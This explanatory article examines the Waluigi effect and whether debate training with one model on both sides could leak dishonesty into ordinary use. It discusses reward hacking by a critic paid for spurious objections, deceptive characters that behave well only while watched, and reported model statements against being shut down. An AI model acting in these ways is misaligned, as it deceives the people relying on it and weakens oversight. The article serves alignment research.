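# The Waluigi effect and debate training with one model on both sides

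## Debate between copies of one model, and the idea that a language model plays characters (2018–2022)

The Waluigi effect is an informal claim about large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots. According to a 2023 forum post, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, training or prompting a model to play a sharply specified character makes the opposite character easy to produce. The name comes from Waluigi, the villainous double of the Nintendo hero Luigi. Debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot check for themselves. Two AI debaters argue before a judge, and training rewards the winner. Researchers often use one model for both debaters. If the claim about characters is right, teaching that model to argue truthfully also makes an untruthful debater easy to produce, and training directly rewards the untruthful debater whenever the model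 wins with a false answer. No publication states this combined argument in full. It is a reconstruction from two separate literatures, and some parts could be true while others are false.

### Debate as a training method

People can train an AI system by demonstrating a task or, if they cannot perform it themselves, by rating the system's attempts. Neither method works when an answer is too hard for people to judge even after they have seen it. To address this, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second AI system point out the answer's flaws.

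Both debaters receive a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge, either a person or a model that predicts people's judgments, reads the exchange and picks a winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob counters with Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of objections to its end, without having to weigh every consideration for and against both places.

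The method depends on the claim that, in a debate, lying is harder than refuting a lie. A dispute over prime numbers shows why that might be true. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the primes below a billion, along with a count for each half of the range. At least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob names it. Alice has to split that half again, Bob again names the false part, and after about thirty rounds they are arguing over whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. In complexity theory, a judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) checks can verify answers to problems in the class NP unaided. With perfectly played debates, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most theorists believe is far larger. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, and write that whether lying is harder for a given kind of question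 and a given judge is an empirical matter.

The system trains by debating against itself, much as Go and chess programs learned by playing themselves, and reward reinforces whatever wins. If refuting lies is easier than lying convincingly, honest arguments should win so regularly that training settles on them. Honest argument would then be a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. After training, a user can skip the debate and take the answer the model would have opened with. The model in use is therefore the same one that debated, and it keeps whatever it learned on either side.

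Whether such training rewards lying depends on who picks the sides. In the 2018 proposal the debaters pick their own, which Irving and colleagues considered an advantage because no player earns a reward for fooling the human. In their own experiment, however, one player had to argue for the true digit in a handwritten image and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels to a judge network that could not see the whole image. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels chosen in debate. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. Honesty had the advantage in this small game, but the experiment does not show how practice at lying affects a model, because both players were search procedures without trained networks.

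Experiments with language models commonly assign each debater a side. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had one copy of a model defend the correct answer to a reading-comprehension question while another copy defended the most tempting wrong one. Half of the speeches in such a design argue for a falsehood. Irving and colleagues had already conceded in the 2018 paper that training a superhuman system to be convincing sounds much like training it to deceive. They considered rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest, but rejected the idea because, without an independent definition of honesty, the pair could collude on lies that sound consistent.

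### One network in both seats

A debate goes wrong if one side is much stronger, because it can tell lies that the other cannot refute. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested using the same weights for both debaters. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts, so two debaters with the same weights are one network reading two different prompts. Each prompt specifies which debater the network is playing and, if sides are assigned, which answer to defend. Irving and colleagues also suggested letting each debater read the other's internal activations from earlier turns, which would make an intentional lie trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

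Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, adjusts the weights so that text which earned a high reward becomes more probable. When two debaters share weights, both contribute to the same adjustment. In a simple version it is proportional to

A₁ ∇ log π(y₁ | x₁) + A₂ ∇ log π(y₂ | x₂)

where x₁ is the first debater's prompt with the debate so far, y₁ is that debater's speech, and π(y₁ | x₁) is the probability that the network gives to the speech. The symbol ∇ marks the direction in which to move the weights to make the speech more probable. A₁, the "advantage", is the reward minus the average reward for that role. *SPIRAL* (2025), a framework for training language models on competitive games, keeps a separate average for each role because one role may be easier to win than the other, and *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes the same device.

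In debates with assigned sides, keeping a separate average for each side gives a larger advantage to each win by the side that wins less often, and the total advantage from wins is the same for both sides whatever the win rate. Suppose a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and the debater with the false answer wins three debates in ten. The false side then averages −0.4 and the true side +0.4, so a win has an advantage of 1.4 for the false side and 0.6 for the true side. Over ten debates, the false side's wins total 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 and the true side's wins total 7 × 0.6 = 4.2.

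When one model plays both debaters, their rewards are opposite, but their terms in the training update generally don't cancel, because the debaters write different speeches after different prompts. Training makes the winner's speech more probable after the winner's prompt and the loser's speech less probable after the loser's prompt, so the network can still learn from the debate. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that the terms cancel exactly in a special case, where a single output serves both players and the training algorithm normalises the two scores together.

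### Pretraining, the base model and RLHF

A language model has already learned a great deal before debate training begins. In pretraining, a developer trains the network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous collection of mostly human writing. The trained network takes the text so far and gives a probability for each possible next token. To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

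A base model is a network that has only been pretrained. It was trained to predict likely text, whether or not the text was true, so it can continue a scammer's pitch as well as a chemistry textbook. It can act as a rough chatbot if the prompt contains a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue, followed by the user's question.

Developers improve on the script with further training (post-training), which commonly includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's replies, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and reinforcement learning moves the language model towards replies with high predicted ratings. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists RLHF alongside fine-tuning on curated conversations and training against a written specification of the wanted character. RLHF can reward a reply that only looks right to the rater, and debate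 is meant to fix this weakness. Arnesen and colleagues treat a single persuader addressing a judge as a simplified version of RLHF, to which debate adds an opponent who raises objections.

### A predictor that can play many characters

Simulator theory, an account of what pretraining produces, was set out by the pseudonymous author janus on the forum LessWrong in September 2022. A predictor of human writing has to continue the words of people with every sort of aim, including opposing ones, and the prediction target favours none of them. Janus therefore separates the simulator, which is the trained predictor, from the simulacra, which are the characters in the text it generates. Janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and a student who fails it, but the exam doesn't test the laws. Similarly, asking whether a base model is honest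 makes sense only once someone specifies which character is speaking.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) gave the idea a more careful vocabulary in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They describe a chatbot as playing a role, more like an improviser than an actor with a script, because the role stays open and narrows as the conversation goes on. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it for a while, then has it reveal the object. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it had never settled on one. They argue that the same is true of characters. At any point in the conversation, there is a distribution of characters compatible with the text so far, which they call a superposition.

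Shanahan and colleagues also apply this account to deception. A model may invent things, repeat an error while playing a truthful character, or play a deceiver. Their example of a deceiver is a base model that a crook has prompted to sell overpriced cars. One buyer knows the mileage and the other knows the age, so the model has to mislead each about a different fact, and an investigator who poses as both buyers can detect the deception. Shanahan and colleagues deny that such a character reveals the model's real self. They think the model has only a repertoire of characters, which includes liars because the training text does.

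They confined all this to base models and said it was unclear how reinforcement learning affects it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to post-trained models. In their account, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They leave open how much of a chatbot's behaviour this explains. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) still treats the first step, that pretraining teaches models to simulate the speakers in their data, as a hypothesis.

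### The mixture formula

The theory has a compact mathematical form. Let c be the text so far, w a possible next word, and i a character. Then

P(w | c) = Σᵢ P(i | c) · P(w | c, i)

In words, the model's probability for the next word is a weighted sum over characters. Each character has its own probability of saying w, and the weight P(i | c) measures how well that character fits the text so far. When a word arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

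P(i | c, w) = P(i | c) · P(w | c, i) / P(w | c)

A character's weight in the mixture increases if that character was more likely than the mixture as a whole to say what was said. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* relies on this idea and calls the updating "roughly" Bayesian.

In a simple example, a model has only two characters, and a whole answer is treated as one word. The honest character starts with weight 0.9 and gives a false answer 5% of the time, by mistake. The liar starts with weight 0.1 and gives a false answer 60% of the time. The chance that the first answer is false is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.105. If it is false, the liar's weight rises to 0.06 / 0.105, or about 0.57, and the chance that the next answer is also false rises to 0.36.

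| Answers so far | Weight of honest character | Weight of liar | Chance that the next answer is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.105 |
| One true | 0.955 | 0.045 | 0.075 |
| One false | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.364 |
| One false, then three true | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.100 |

With these invented numbers, it takes three true answers to undo one false one. This is because a false answer is twelve times as likely from the liar as from the honest character, while a true answer is only about 2.4 times as likely from the honest character as from the liar. If the liar answered truthfully exactly as often as the honest character, its weight would stay at 0.1 permanently.

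It is less certain how well the formula describes real models. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write it as an integral over speakers' states (their emotions, beliefs and goals) and apply it to human writing. A base model inherits the mixture to the extent that it has learned to match that writing. In support, they compared base models from several families with their instruction-tuned versions, which had been further trained as assistants. Human dialogue was about as predictable to the base models as their own output. The tuned models' own output was very predictable to them, and human dialogue was much less so. This is good evidence that base models track the distribution of human speech, but weaker evidence for the characters themselves, since the same probabilities can be split into characters in more than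 one way.

Kang and colleagues conclude that the simple mixture formula no longer holds for tuned models, because the personality in the models' replies has become largely independent of the context. Arnesen and colleagues built their debaters from an instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3, so the formula describes those debaters approximately at best.

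## The 2023 claim that specifying a character makes its opposite easy to produce

The mixture formula allows any character to gain weight as a conversation goes on. The Waluigi effect is the further prediction that the inverse character will gain weight. This character has the same traits and skills as the wanted one, except that one or more traits are reversed. On 20 February 2023, according to Know Your Meme, the Twitter user @repligate applied the phrase to a discussion of Microsoft's Bing Chat. Cleo Nardo gave the fullest account in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, published on LessWrong on 3 March 2023. Readers raised many of the main objections in the comments, and Nardo answered some of them there.

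### The definition and the croissant example

Under Nardo's definition, training a model to satisfy a desirable property P makes it easier to get the model to satisfy "the exact opposite of property P". This compares the model after training with the model before. LessWrong's wiki entry *Waluigi Effect* (2023) omits the comparison and describes only how easily a user can prompt a model into the opposite personality. That could be easy even if training had made it harder than before. One commenter on Nardo's post thought that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to be nice, which made mean replies harder to get and therefore more remarkable when someone got one.

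Nardo begins with prompts in which a developer specifies a character by describing it. A prompt might present Alice as a smart, honest assistant who never repeats common misconceptions. This should make the model's answers more accurate, because such characters are more often correct in human writing. But the description is only more text, and the model has to infer what kind of document would contain it. Nardo contrasts Alice with Jane, who has an IQ of 9000 and is perfectly honest. Such descriptions appear mostly in bad fiction, where supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes, so Jane should give worse answers than Alice. Adding a sentence that says the story is true would not help, because that sentence would be part of the story too. Nardo reported no measurements of these effects, and a commenter complained about the omission.

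The main example is a prompt in which Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and would never eat one. Bob agrees, adds "Boo France", and says he is loyal to the full English breakfast. The user's question comes next, and the model answers as Bob. Someone who read this exchange on the first page of a novel might suspect a dystopia in which Bob secretly loves croissants and is lying to the breakfast police. The exchange could also come from a romantic comedy or an advertisement in which Bob really does dislike croissants. Nardo expects the model's output to reflect the same possibilities, which would make Bob a mixture of a Luigi who hates croissants and a Waluigi who pretends to. This Waluigi is more of a rebel than a villain, and so far he has said exactly what the Luigi would say.

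### Rules and villains in the training text

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* gives three explanations for the effect. Nardo regards them as one explanation expressed in three ways, but they rest on different assumptions. The explanations from rules and from stories depend on what people happen to write, while the explanation from description length would apply to almost any training text.

The explanation from rules is that people write a rule down where others break it. A visitor to a forum with the rule "DO NOT DISCUSS PINK ELEPHANTS" will expect more talk of pink elephants there than on other forums. Nardo argues that a language model learns this pattern and extends it to rules it has never seen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 10,000 forums has a thread about pink elephants, but one in 50 does among forums that ban the subject. Such a thread is then 200 times as likely on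 a forum with the rule, although 49 out of 50 of those forums still have none. Similarly, a list of prohibitions in a chatbot's prompt could make violations more likely, but they could still be rare.

The explanation from stories is that a protagonist usually comes with an antagonist who has the opposite traits. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita love dogs, live simply and want a family. Cruella de Vil hates dogs, wants money and fur, and has no children. A reader who has met the couple can guess what the villain will be like, and Nardo expects a language model to guess equally well. However, the antagonist in these stories is a second character, whereas a chatbot that turns bad is one speaker who changes. The LessWrong entry cites a closer match, the "Evil All Along" plot, in which an apparently good character turns out to have been a villain from the start.

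Both explanations weaken if the model can distinguish a chatbot conversation from a novel. One commenter argued that the training text of the time contained few conversations with helpful AI assistants, so the model had to infer how they go. If developers added many conversations in which the assistant stays in character, the model would learn that the usual plots don't apply to assistants. Another commenter observed that real conversations seldom have a twist. Nardo agreed that a prompt laid out like a forum thread shifts the mixture away from fiction, but replied that real forums contain some Waluigis too and that a user can shift it back by writing in the style of fiction.

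A September 2023 reply on LessWrong questioned whether better heroes come with worse villains. It scored some well-known stories out of ten for good and evil. *The Lord of the Rings* received ten for both, but many children's stories received seven for good and only one for evil. The exercise was informal, but it suggests that stories do not teach a model a fixed relation between good and evil.

### The description-length argument

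Nardo's remaining explanation treats a character as a list of traits, each with a number for how far the character has it or lacks it. ChatGPT's list might include polite (+0.8), politically liberal (+0.4), racist (−0.7), smart (+0.3) and deceitful (−0.2). The traits are complicated ideas, but the numbers are simple. Nardo states the difference in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given thing. K(waluigi | luigi) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the inverse when it can read the wanted character as input. The argument is that

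K(waluigi | luigi) ≪ K(waluigi)

where ≪ means "is much smaller than".

Suppose a character has 20 traits, each drawn from a catalogue of 4,096. Picking a trait takes 12 bits, because 2¹² = 4,096, and choosing between it and its opposite takes one more. The whole character therefore takes 20 × (12 + 1) = 260 bits. Describing the inverse from scratch also takes 260 bits, but someone who already has the wanted character can describe its inverse in a few bits with the instruction "reverse everything". Reversing one particular trait takes about five bits, enough to pick one out of 20, and choosing separately whether to reverse each trait takes 20 bits.

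Given the inverse, the wanted character also takes about 5 bits to specify instead of 260. Description length therefore gives no reason to expect good characters to turn bad more readily than bad ones turn good. Several commenters wanted to exploit this by training a model to be harmful and then reversing it. Nardo answered that a character who only pretends to be harmful will still do harmful things, such as giving out dangerous information. That may be right, but the bit count does not support this claim about how double agents behave.

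A short description also doesn't guarantee a high probability. Nardo conceded that the relevant quantity inside a model is probably "semiotic complexity",

S(x) = −log₂ P(x)

where P(x) is the probability that the model gives to character x. By this measure, a character with a probability of 1/32 costs 5 bits. Nardo expected the two kinds of complexity to agree up to a constant, but acknowledged that a step was missing from the argument. They can differ a great deal in a trained model. A developer might train a model until the inverse had a probability of one in a trillion, or about 40 bits, while "the opposite of the wanted character" remained as short a description as ever.

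Under Bayes' rule, a character becomes more probable by fitting the text. In the croissant example, suppose that before the dialogue a sincere croissant hater has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a croissant lover 1 in 10,000. Compared with the hater, a lover who hides his tastes is just as likely to produce the dialogue, an open one is a million times less likely, and any other speaker is 10,000 times less likely. The table treats the two kinds of lover as separate cases.

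| Speaker | Before the dialogue | After, if the lover hides his tastes | After, if the lover is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croissant hater | 0.1% | 83.3% | 90.9% |
| Croissant lover | 0.01% | 8.3% | 0.000009% |
| Anyone else | 99.89% | 8.3% | 9.1% |

Both lovers are the same few bits away from the hater, but the dialogue makes the hidden one about 800 times as probable and the open one about 1,100 times less probable. The hidden one gains because the dialogue rules out nearly everyone except him and the hater. This supports a limited version of Nardo's claim, that specifying a character makes a disguised inverse more likely than it was when the speaker could have been anyone. The sincere hater is still ten times as likely as the disguised lover, and that ratio depends on how common such disguises are in the training text.

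### Traits that the model already knows

The figure of 260 bits is based on the assumption that traits take many bits to specify, but a language model has already learned many complicated ideas in pretraining. A commenter on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* counted the tokens needed to call up Captain Picard from *Star Trek*. His name takes two, and putting "Evil" in front takes one more. Making him a secret agent of the Romulans, an enemy power, arguably takes more tokens than his name. By this count, reversing a character does not always take far fewer tokens than specifying it.

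The reply of September 2023 raised a similar objection about simple traits. A base model can play a kind or an unkind person on request because it has learned what both words mean from its training text. Training it to be kind should therefore save little effort for someone who wants it to be unkind. But the author expected such training to save effort when the character is elaborate, like ChatGPT's, because its opposite would take a lot of work to build from scratch.

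The author also pointed out that a user who starts from the trained model must first overcome its training. If that costs J bits, the cheap-inverse claim is true only when

J + S(waluigi | luigi) < S(waluigi)

J must be below 255 for a character that takes 260 bits to specify from scratch and 5 bits by reversal, but below 9 for a familiar trait that takes 10 bits from scratch and 1 bit by reversal. These figures are invented, but they show how successful training could make the inverse of a simple trait take more bits to specify. Commenters on Nardo's post disagreed about whether training helps at all. One thought it plausible that a model must learn what unfriendliness is to avoid it. Another replied that the model has probably learned this in pretraining, which is far longer, and that the later training only steers it.

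Whether truthfulness counts as a simple trait depends partly on what its opposite is. The September reply disputed that every trait has an exact opposite, since the opposite of a Christian preacher could be a Satanist, an atheist or a scientist. Similarly, the opposite of a truthful speaker could be someone who sometimes says false things, someone who doesn't care what is true, or someone who always lies.

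A base model already produces falsehoods readily, so truthfulness training should make it hardly any easier for a user to get one false statement. A consistent liar is harder to produce, because the model must identify the right answer every time to avoid giving it. Nardo's examples suggest that base models often fail to give the right answer. If a prompt asks which colour angers a bull, the likely continuation is "red", which is wrong but is what people commonly write.

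Suppose a base model answers 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and truthfulness training raises this to 95. Reversing every answer would produce 80 false answers before training and 95 after. Truthfulness training could therefore make a consistent liar easier to obtain, if the trained model still obeys an instruction to reverse its answers. The September reply makes a related distinction between how probable inverse characters are and how good they are at the unwanted behaviour. Training could make them both less probable and more competent.

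Nardo also cited the success of jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a chatbot to break its developer's rules. A commenter objected that more capable models follow strange prompts better anyway, and that ChatGPT's training seemed to have made it more resistant to such attacks. Separating these explanations would require comparing the same model before and after training, which Nardo's post does not do.

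### Whether training on human approval removes the inverse

Developers use RLHF partly to remove unwanted behaviour. Nardo's survival claim is that RLHF, because it trains on human approval, leaves inverse characters in place if they behave well while observed. The secret croissant lover, for example, knows that the breakfast police are watching, so he gives the answers they want, and human raters approve. Nardo went further, writing that "RLHF selects for the waluigi along with the luigi" and that RLHF was probably making a catastrophe more likely.

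A commenter on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same picture. Whenever a character misbehaves during training, a low reward makes it less probable, so characters lose weight roughly in proportion to how often they misbehave. In a simplified version, each training conversation multiplies a character's weight by the fraction of the time it behaves well. After 100 conversations, a character that misbehaves 5% of the time has 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of its original weight, one that misbehaves 0.1% of the time has about 90%, and one that never misbehaves has all of it. Nardo partly agreed, writing in the comments that the Waluigis left after training would be deceptive from the start, each with its own trigger phrase.

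As evidence, Nardo quoted a summary of experiments by Ethan Perez and co-authors (2022). According to the summary, language models expressed a preference not to be shut down, some awareness of being language models, and a willingness to coordinate with other AIs. Most of these measures increased with model size and the number of RLHF steps. But a commenter who disputed this reading reported that the stated desire for self-replication fell with RLHF. Agreeableness and conscientiousness rose, and Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism fell, as one would expect from training a model to be helpful. Most of the tests also asked for only a one-word yes or no. On these second-hand accounts, RLHF made models express some worrying attitudes more often, but this is weak evidence for hidden inverse characters, since a character who behaves well whenever observed would presumably give reassuring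 answers to a questionnaire too.

Another commenter asked for a causal path by which RLHF would strengthen a Waluigi that never shows itself more than it strengthens the Luigi. Reward acts on the text a model produces, so if both characters would write the same text, rewarding that text favours neither of them. A character who acts like the Luigi for a while and then rants about toaster ovens would also earn good ratings until the rant, but nobody worries about this character, because it probably never appeared in training.

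Nardo answered that Perez's experiments had shown RLHF making characters more deceptive, and offered a thought experiment in which someone starts killing those who behave badly among a thousand characters with different goals. The rest see this and become deceptive to stay alive. Nardo added that readers could probably ignore the argument if it did not translate into the mechanics of deep learning. The commenter replied that training doesn't work that way. Another reader explained that a model has a single set of beliefs about who is speaking, which each training step adjusts slightly, and not a population of separate characters for training to select from.

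Another comment reduced the dispute to three characters with equal weight: Luigi, Waluigi and Bowser, an open villain from the same games. If RLHF eliminates Bowser and does nothing else, Luigi and Waluigi each go from a third of the total weight to a half. In this case, Nardo's claim that Waluigi survives is correct, but so is the objection that RLHF gave him no advantage over Luigi.

One commenter proposed a way that training for good behaviour could also strengthen its opposite, though this remained a conjecture. Part of a network might produce good behaviour when some internal quantity is positive and the reverse when it is negative. If the quantity stays positive throughout training, reward could strengthen the whole mechanism, including the half that was never used. The commenter had found that a small agent trained to balance a pole failed when one of its inputs moved far from its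 usual value. A suitable prompt could also flip the sign of some neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. Another reader objected that a Waluigi would have to be skilled at the wrong thing, not just fail at the task.

The weaker version of the survival claim, that RLHF cannot directly penalise behaviour that never appears in training, is more plausible. But it applies to the toaster-oven character as much as to the Waluigi. Treating the Waluigi as the greater danger requires assuming that it had more weight before RLHF began, which again depends on how often the training text contains villains in disguise.

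### The drift claim and its independence from the others

Nardo also tentatively conjectured that, during a long conversation, a model tends to move from the wanted character to its inverse and not back. This drift claim differs from the easy-inverse claim, which concerns how much effort a user needs to reverse the character, and from the survival claim, which concerns what RLHF fails to remove.

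Any of the three claims could be true without the others. If a model reversed its character easily on request but never unprompted, the easy-inverse claim would be true and the drift claim false. If RLHF left a disguised inverse in place but made it harder to bring out than in the base model, the survival claim would be true and the easy-inverse claim false. If RLHF removed every disguised character, the survival claim would be false, but a user could still obtain the inverse easily by describing it as the opposite of the character the model already plays.

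## What the claim predicts when one model is trained on both sides of a debate

Training one model on both sides of a debate adds a fourth claim to these three. The leakage claim is that dishonesty practised in debate shows up when people use the model outside debate. It is the conclusion of the following argument:

1. Debate training specifies a truthful debater.
2. Once a model can play a truthful debater, the inverse character takes little extra description.
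3. If the debaters have assigned sides, training also rewards the same weights for playing the inverse.
4. The two debaters share their knowledge and skill, because they are one network.
5. Dishonesty therefore becomes easier to elicit outside debate.

Only premise 2 depends on the Waluigi effect. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* argues that a trait takes many bits to describe and its sign takes few, and premise 2 applies this reasoning to truthfulness. Premise 3 describes a choice the developer makes, premise 4 follows from sharing weights, and the step to the conclusion is a prediction about how training generalises.

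If premise 3 holds, premise 2 is nearly redundant. Training has already produced the dishonest debater, so nobody has to find it by reversing a description of the honest one. At most, premise 2 would explain why the model quickly learns to argue the false side. The argument then depends on whether the dishonest behaviour stays within debates.

Training a model on both sides of a debate could therefore make lies easier to elicit either because the model practices defending false answers or because learning to defend true answers also makes the opposite behavior easier to elicit. A developer could compare these explanations by training one copy of a model only to defend true answers, against an opponent that never changes, and another copy on both sides. Lies should become easier to elicit from both copies if the second explanation is right, but only from the copy trained on both sides if the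 effect comes from practice.

### How much the false side learns

The false side can improve even though the true side usually wins. In the earlier example, where the true side wins 70% of debates, each false-side win has an advantage of +1.4 and each false-side loss −0.6. Training makes the false arguments that convinced the judge more probable and the ones that failed less probable, so the false side gets better at convincing the judge while losing most of its debates. This would happen even without subtracting each side's average, which reduces noise but doesn't change the expected update. The size of the effect depends on how often the false side wins. If it wins a fraction p of debates, the total advantage from its wins is 2p(1 − p) per debate. Over ten debates, the total is 4.2 when p is 30%, 0.95 when p is 5% and about 0.2 when p is 1%. If the true side came to win almost every time,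 practice on the false side would teach the model very little.

Premise 1 may not hold. If each prompt names an answer and instructs the debater to defend it, both sides read the same kind of prompt, and the network has to work out which answer is true. All the winning speeches could then come from one character, an advocate who defends whatever answer the prompt names. In that case training has not specified a truthful debater, and the debater on the false side is the same advocate with a weaker case rather than the inverse of a truthful one.

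This reading is weaker if the two sides need different methods. A debater with the true answer can often quote the relevant passage and explain it, while a debater with the false answer may have to omit or misread that passage. The network could then learn two styles of argument and select one based on whether it rates the answer as true, which would be much closer to a truthful debater and its inverse.

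### Free choice of answer

Premise 3 fails by design when debaters choose their own answers, as in the 2018 proposal. Irving and colleagues contrasted this freedom with legal argument and competitive debating, and suggested telling the judge to penalise misleading statements that the opponent exposes. In their digit experiment, they assigned one player to lie, but only as a test. If an honest player beats every liar, a debater trained to play as well as possible should become honest. They also suggested assigning sides when the debaters are people, since both might otherwise prefer to tell the truth.

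Even when debaters choose their own answers, training can still reward dishonesty. A debater that mistakenly opens with a wrong answer has to defend it or lose, and training rewards the defence if it succeeds. Irving and colleagues considered using a different agent for each turn, so that the seventh speaker would have no reason to defend the second speaker's error. They also expected a losing debater to gamble, possibly by lying, because a win-or-lose verdict makes a heavy defeat no worse than a narrow one. Graded scores from the judge could discourage this.

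Training could also go in circles. Both debaters become honest and lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, then one starts lying again and wins for a while. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that ruled this out, although self-play had worked well in other games.

Some designs don't assign an answer but do fix one debater's stance towards it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used one Google DeepMind model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from an AI model's ratings, and reward hacking means exploiting errors in those ratings.) A weaker model judged eight times whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

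The critic's reward was one minus the solver's, apart from penalties for format and length, so when the solution was correct, the critic could earn reward only from mistaken votes. If it conceded a correct solution and the judge then voted unanimously for that solution, the critic would receive nothing, but it would receive 0.125 for a spurious objection that won a single vote. At the solver's peak accuracy of about 75% on held-out problems, the critic would face a correct answer in roughly three debates out of four. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode the instruction.

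This design rewards false accusations without assigning a false answer. It would support a version of premise 3 in which the inverse of the truthful solver is a dishonest critic. But Kenton and colleagues left the effects of debate training on deception to future work, so their experiment doesn't show whether the model keeps the critic's habits in ordinary use.

If a debate design gave neither debater a reason to lie, the argument would have to rely on premise 2. The Waluigi effect therefore matters most in debates that reward falsehood least. An objection to applying it there is that truthfulness is a familiar trait, and a model can already play its opposite before any debate training.

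### Advocates, liars and careless speakers

A debater can defend a false answer without lying. Lying, in the ordinary sense, means saying something one believes to be false so that someone else will believe it. When the judge knows that the debaters were assigned their sides, a debater who argues for an answer does not vouch for it. The judge expects the best available case for each answer and has to compare them. A debater can still lie about the details, by inventing a quotation or misreporting a calculation, because the judge relies on those as evidence.

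The mixture formula gives an idea of how much this difference could matter. In the earlier example, an honest character started with a weight of 0.9 and a liar with 0.1. The table shows the liar's weight after each of three kinds of speech, using invented probabilities for all three.

| What the speaker does | Chance if honest | Chance if a liar | Liar's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers a false answer | 5% | 60% | 0.57 |
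| Defends a false answer on instruction | 90% | 95% | 0.10 |
| Invents a quotation during a debate | 2% | 40% | 0.69 |

An honest person will usually argue an assigned side when everyone knows the rules, so the speech is almost no evidence about the speaker's honesty, while an invented quotation is strong evidence of dishonesty. These figures describe what a reader should infer from a text, not what training does to a network. But if training strengthens whichever characters were likely to produce the winning speech, the same comparison applies, and assigned-side debate would do little harm when selective argument wins and much more when fabrication wins.

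The comparison also complicates the case for letting debaters choose their side. Debaters who choose should defend falsehoods less often, but when they do defend one, they are not following an instruction. Each falsehood is therefore stronger evidence that the debater is a liar, and rewarding it could do more damage than rewarding a speech for an assigned side.

The judge's behaviour matters as well as the rules. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a critic reliably helped a judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's position as a claim to verify rather than testimony to summarise. A judge that treats it as testimony may accept a false conclusion on the advocate's word. The advocacy then has the same effect as a lie, and training rewards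 that effect.

An advocate is also only one possible opposite of a truthful speaker. The LessWrong reply *thoughts on the waluigi effect* (September 2023) argued that traits have no single exact opposite. If that is right, the opposite could also be a consistent liar or a speaker who doesn't care whether a statement is true.

These characters would behave differently outside debate. Suppose a model knows the answers to 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions and guesses half of the remaining ten correctly. A truthful character would give 95 correct answers. If the careless speaker says whatever the listener seems to expect, and the listener's expectations are right 60 times, it would give 60 correct answers.

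| Character | Correct answers when nobody assigns a side | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent liar | 5 | What the model believes, reversed |
| Careless speaker | 60 | What the listener seems to expect |
| Advocate | 95 | Any instruction to defend a side |

A test with ordinary questions would quickly detect the liar. It would also show the careless speaker's errors, though they might look like ignorance. It would miss the advocate, who answers as well as the truthful character until something in the conversation resembles an assignment to defend a position. For example, if a user asks the model to check its earlier answer, the model might defend the answer instead of looking for mistakes. That would be a serious fault in a system that people rely on to report problems with its own work.

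Debate training seems more likely to produce an advocate or a careless speaker than a consistent liar. The judge's verdict depends on the speech, so a persuasive falsehood earns the same reward whether or not the model knew it was false. Knowing the truth helps the model argue the false side only when it can use that knowledge to hide the weak points of its case. A consistent liar has to know the truth about every question and then avoid it, even when doing so earns no reward.

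### From the debate to ordinary use

Even if a network learns to lie in debates, it may lie only there. Training makes false arguments more likely after prompts that set up a debate, and the network can learn to make them only after such prompts. The leakage claim is true only if false arguments also become more likely after other prompts.

Elicitation cost, the effort needed to get a given behaviour from a model, makes this more precise. Part of that effort goes into overcoming the model's training. When a prompt assigns the false side, that part should be close to zero, because training rewarded the model for obeying such prompts. For an ordinary question, it may not change at all, but the leakage claim implies that it falls there too.

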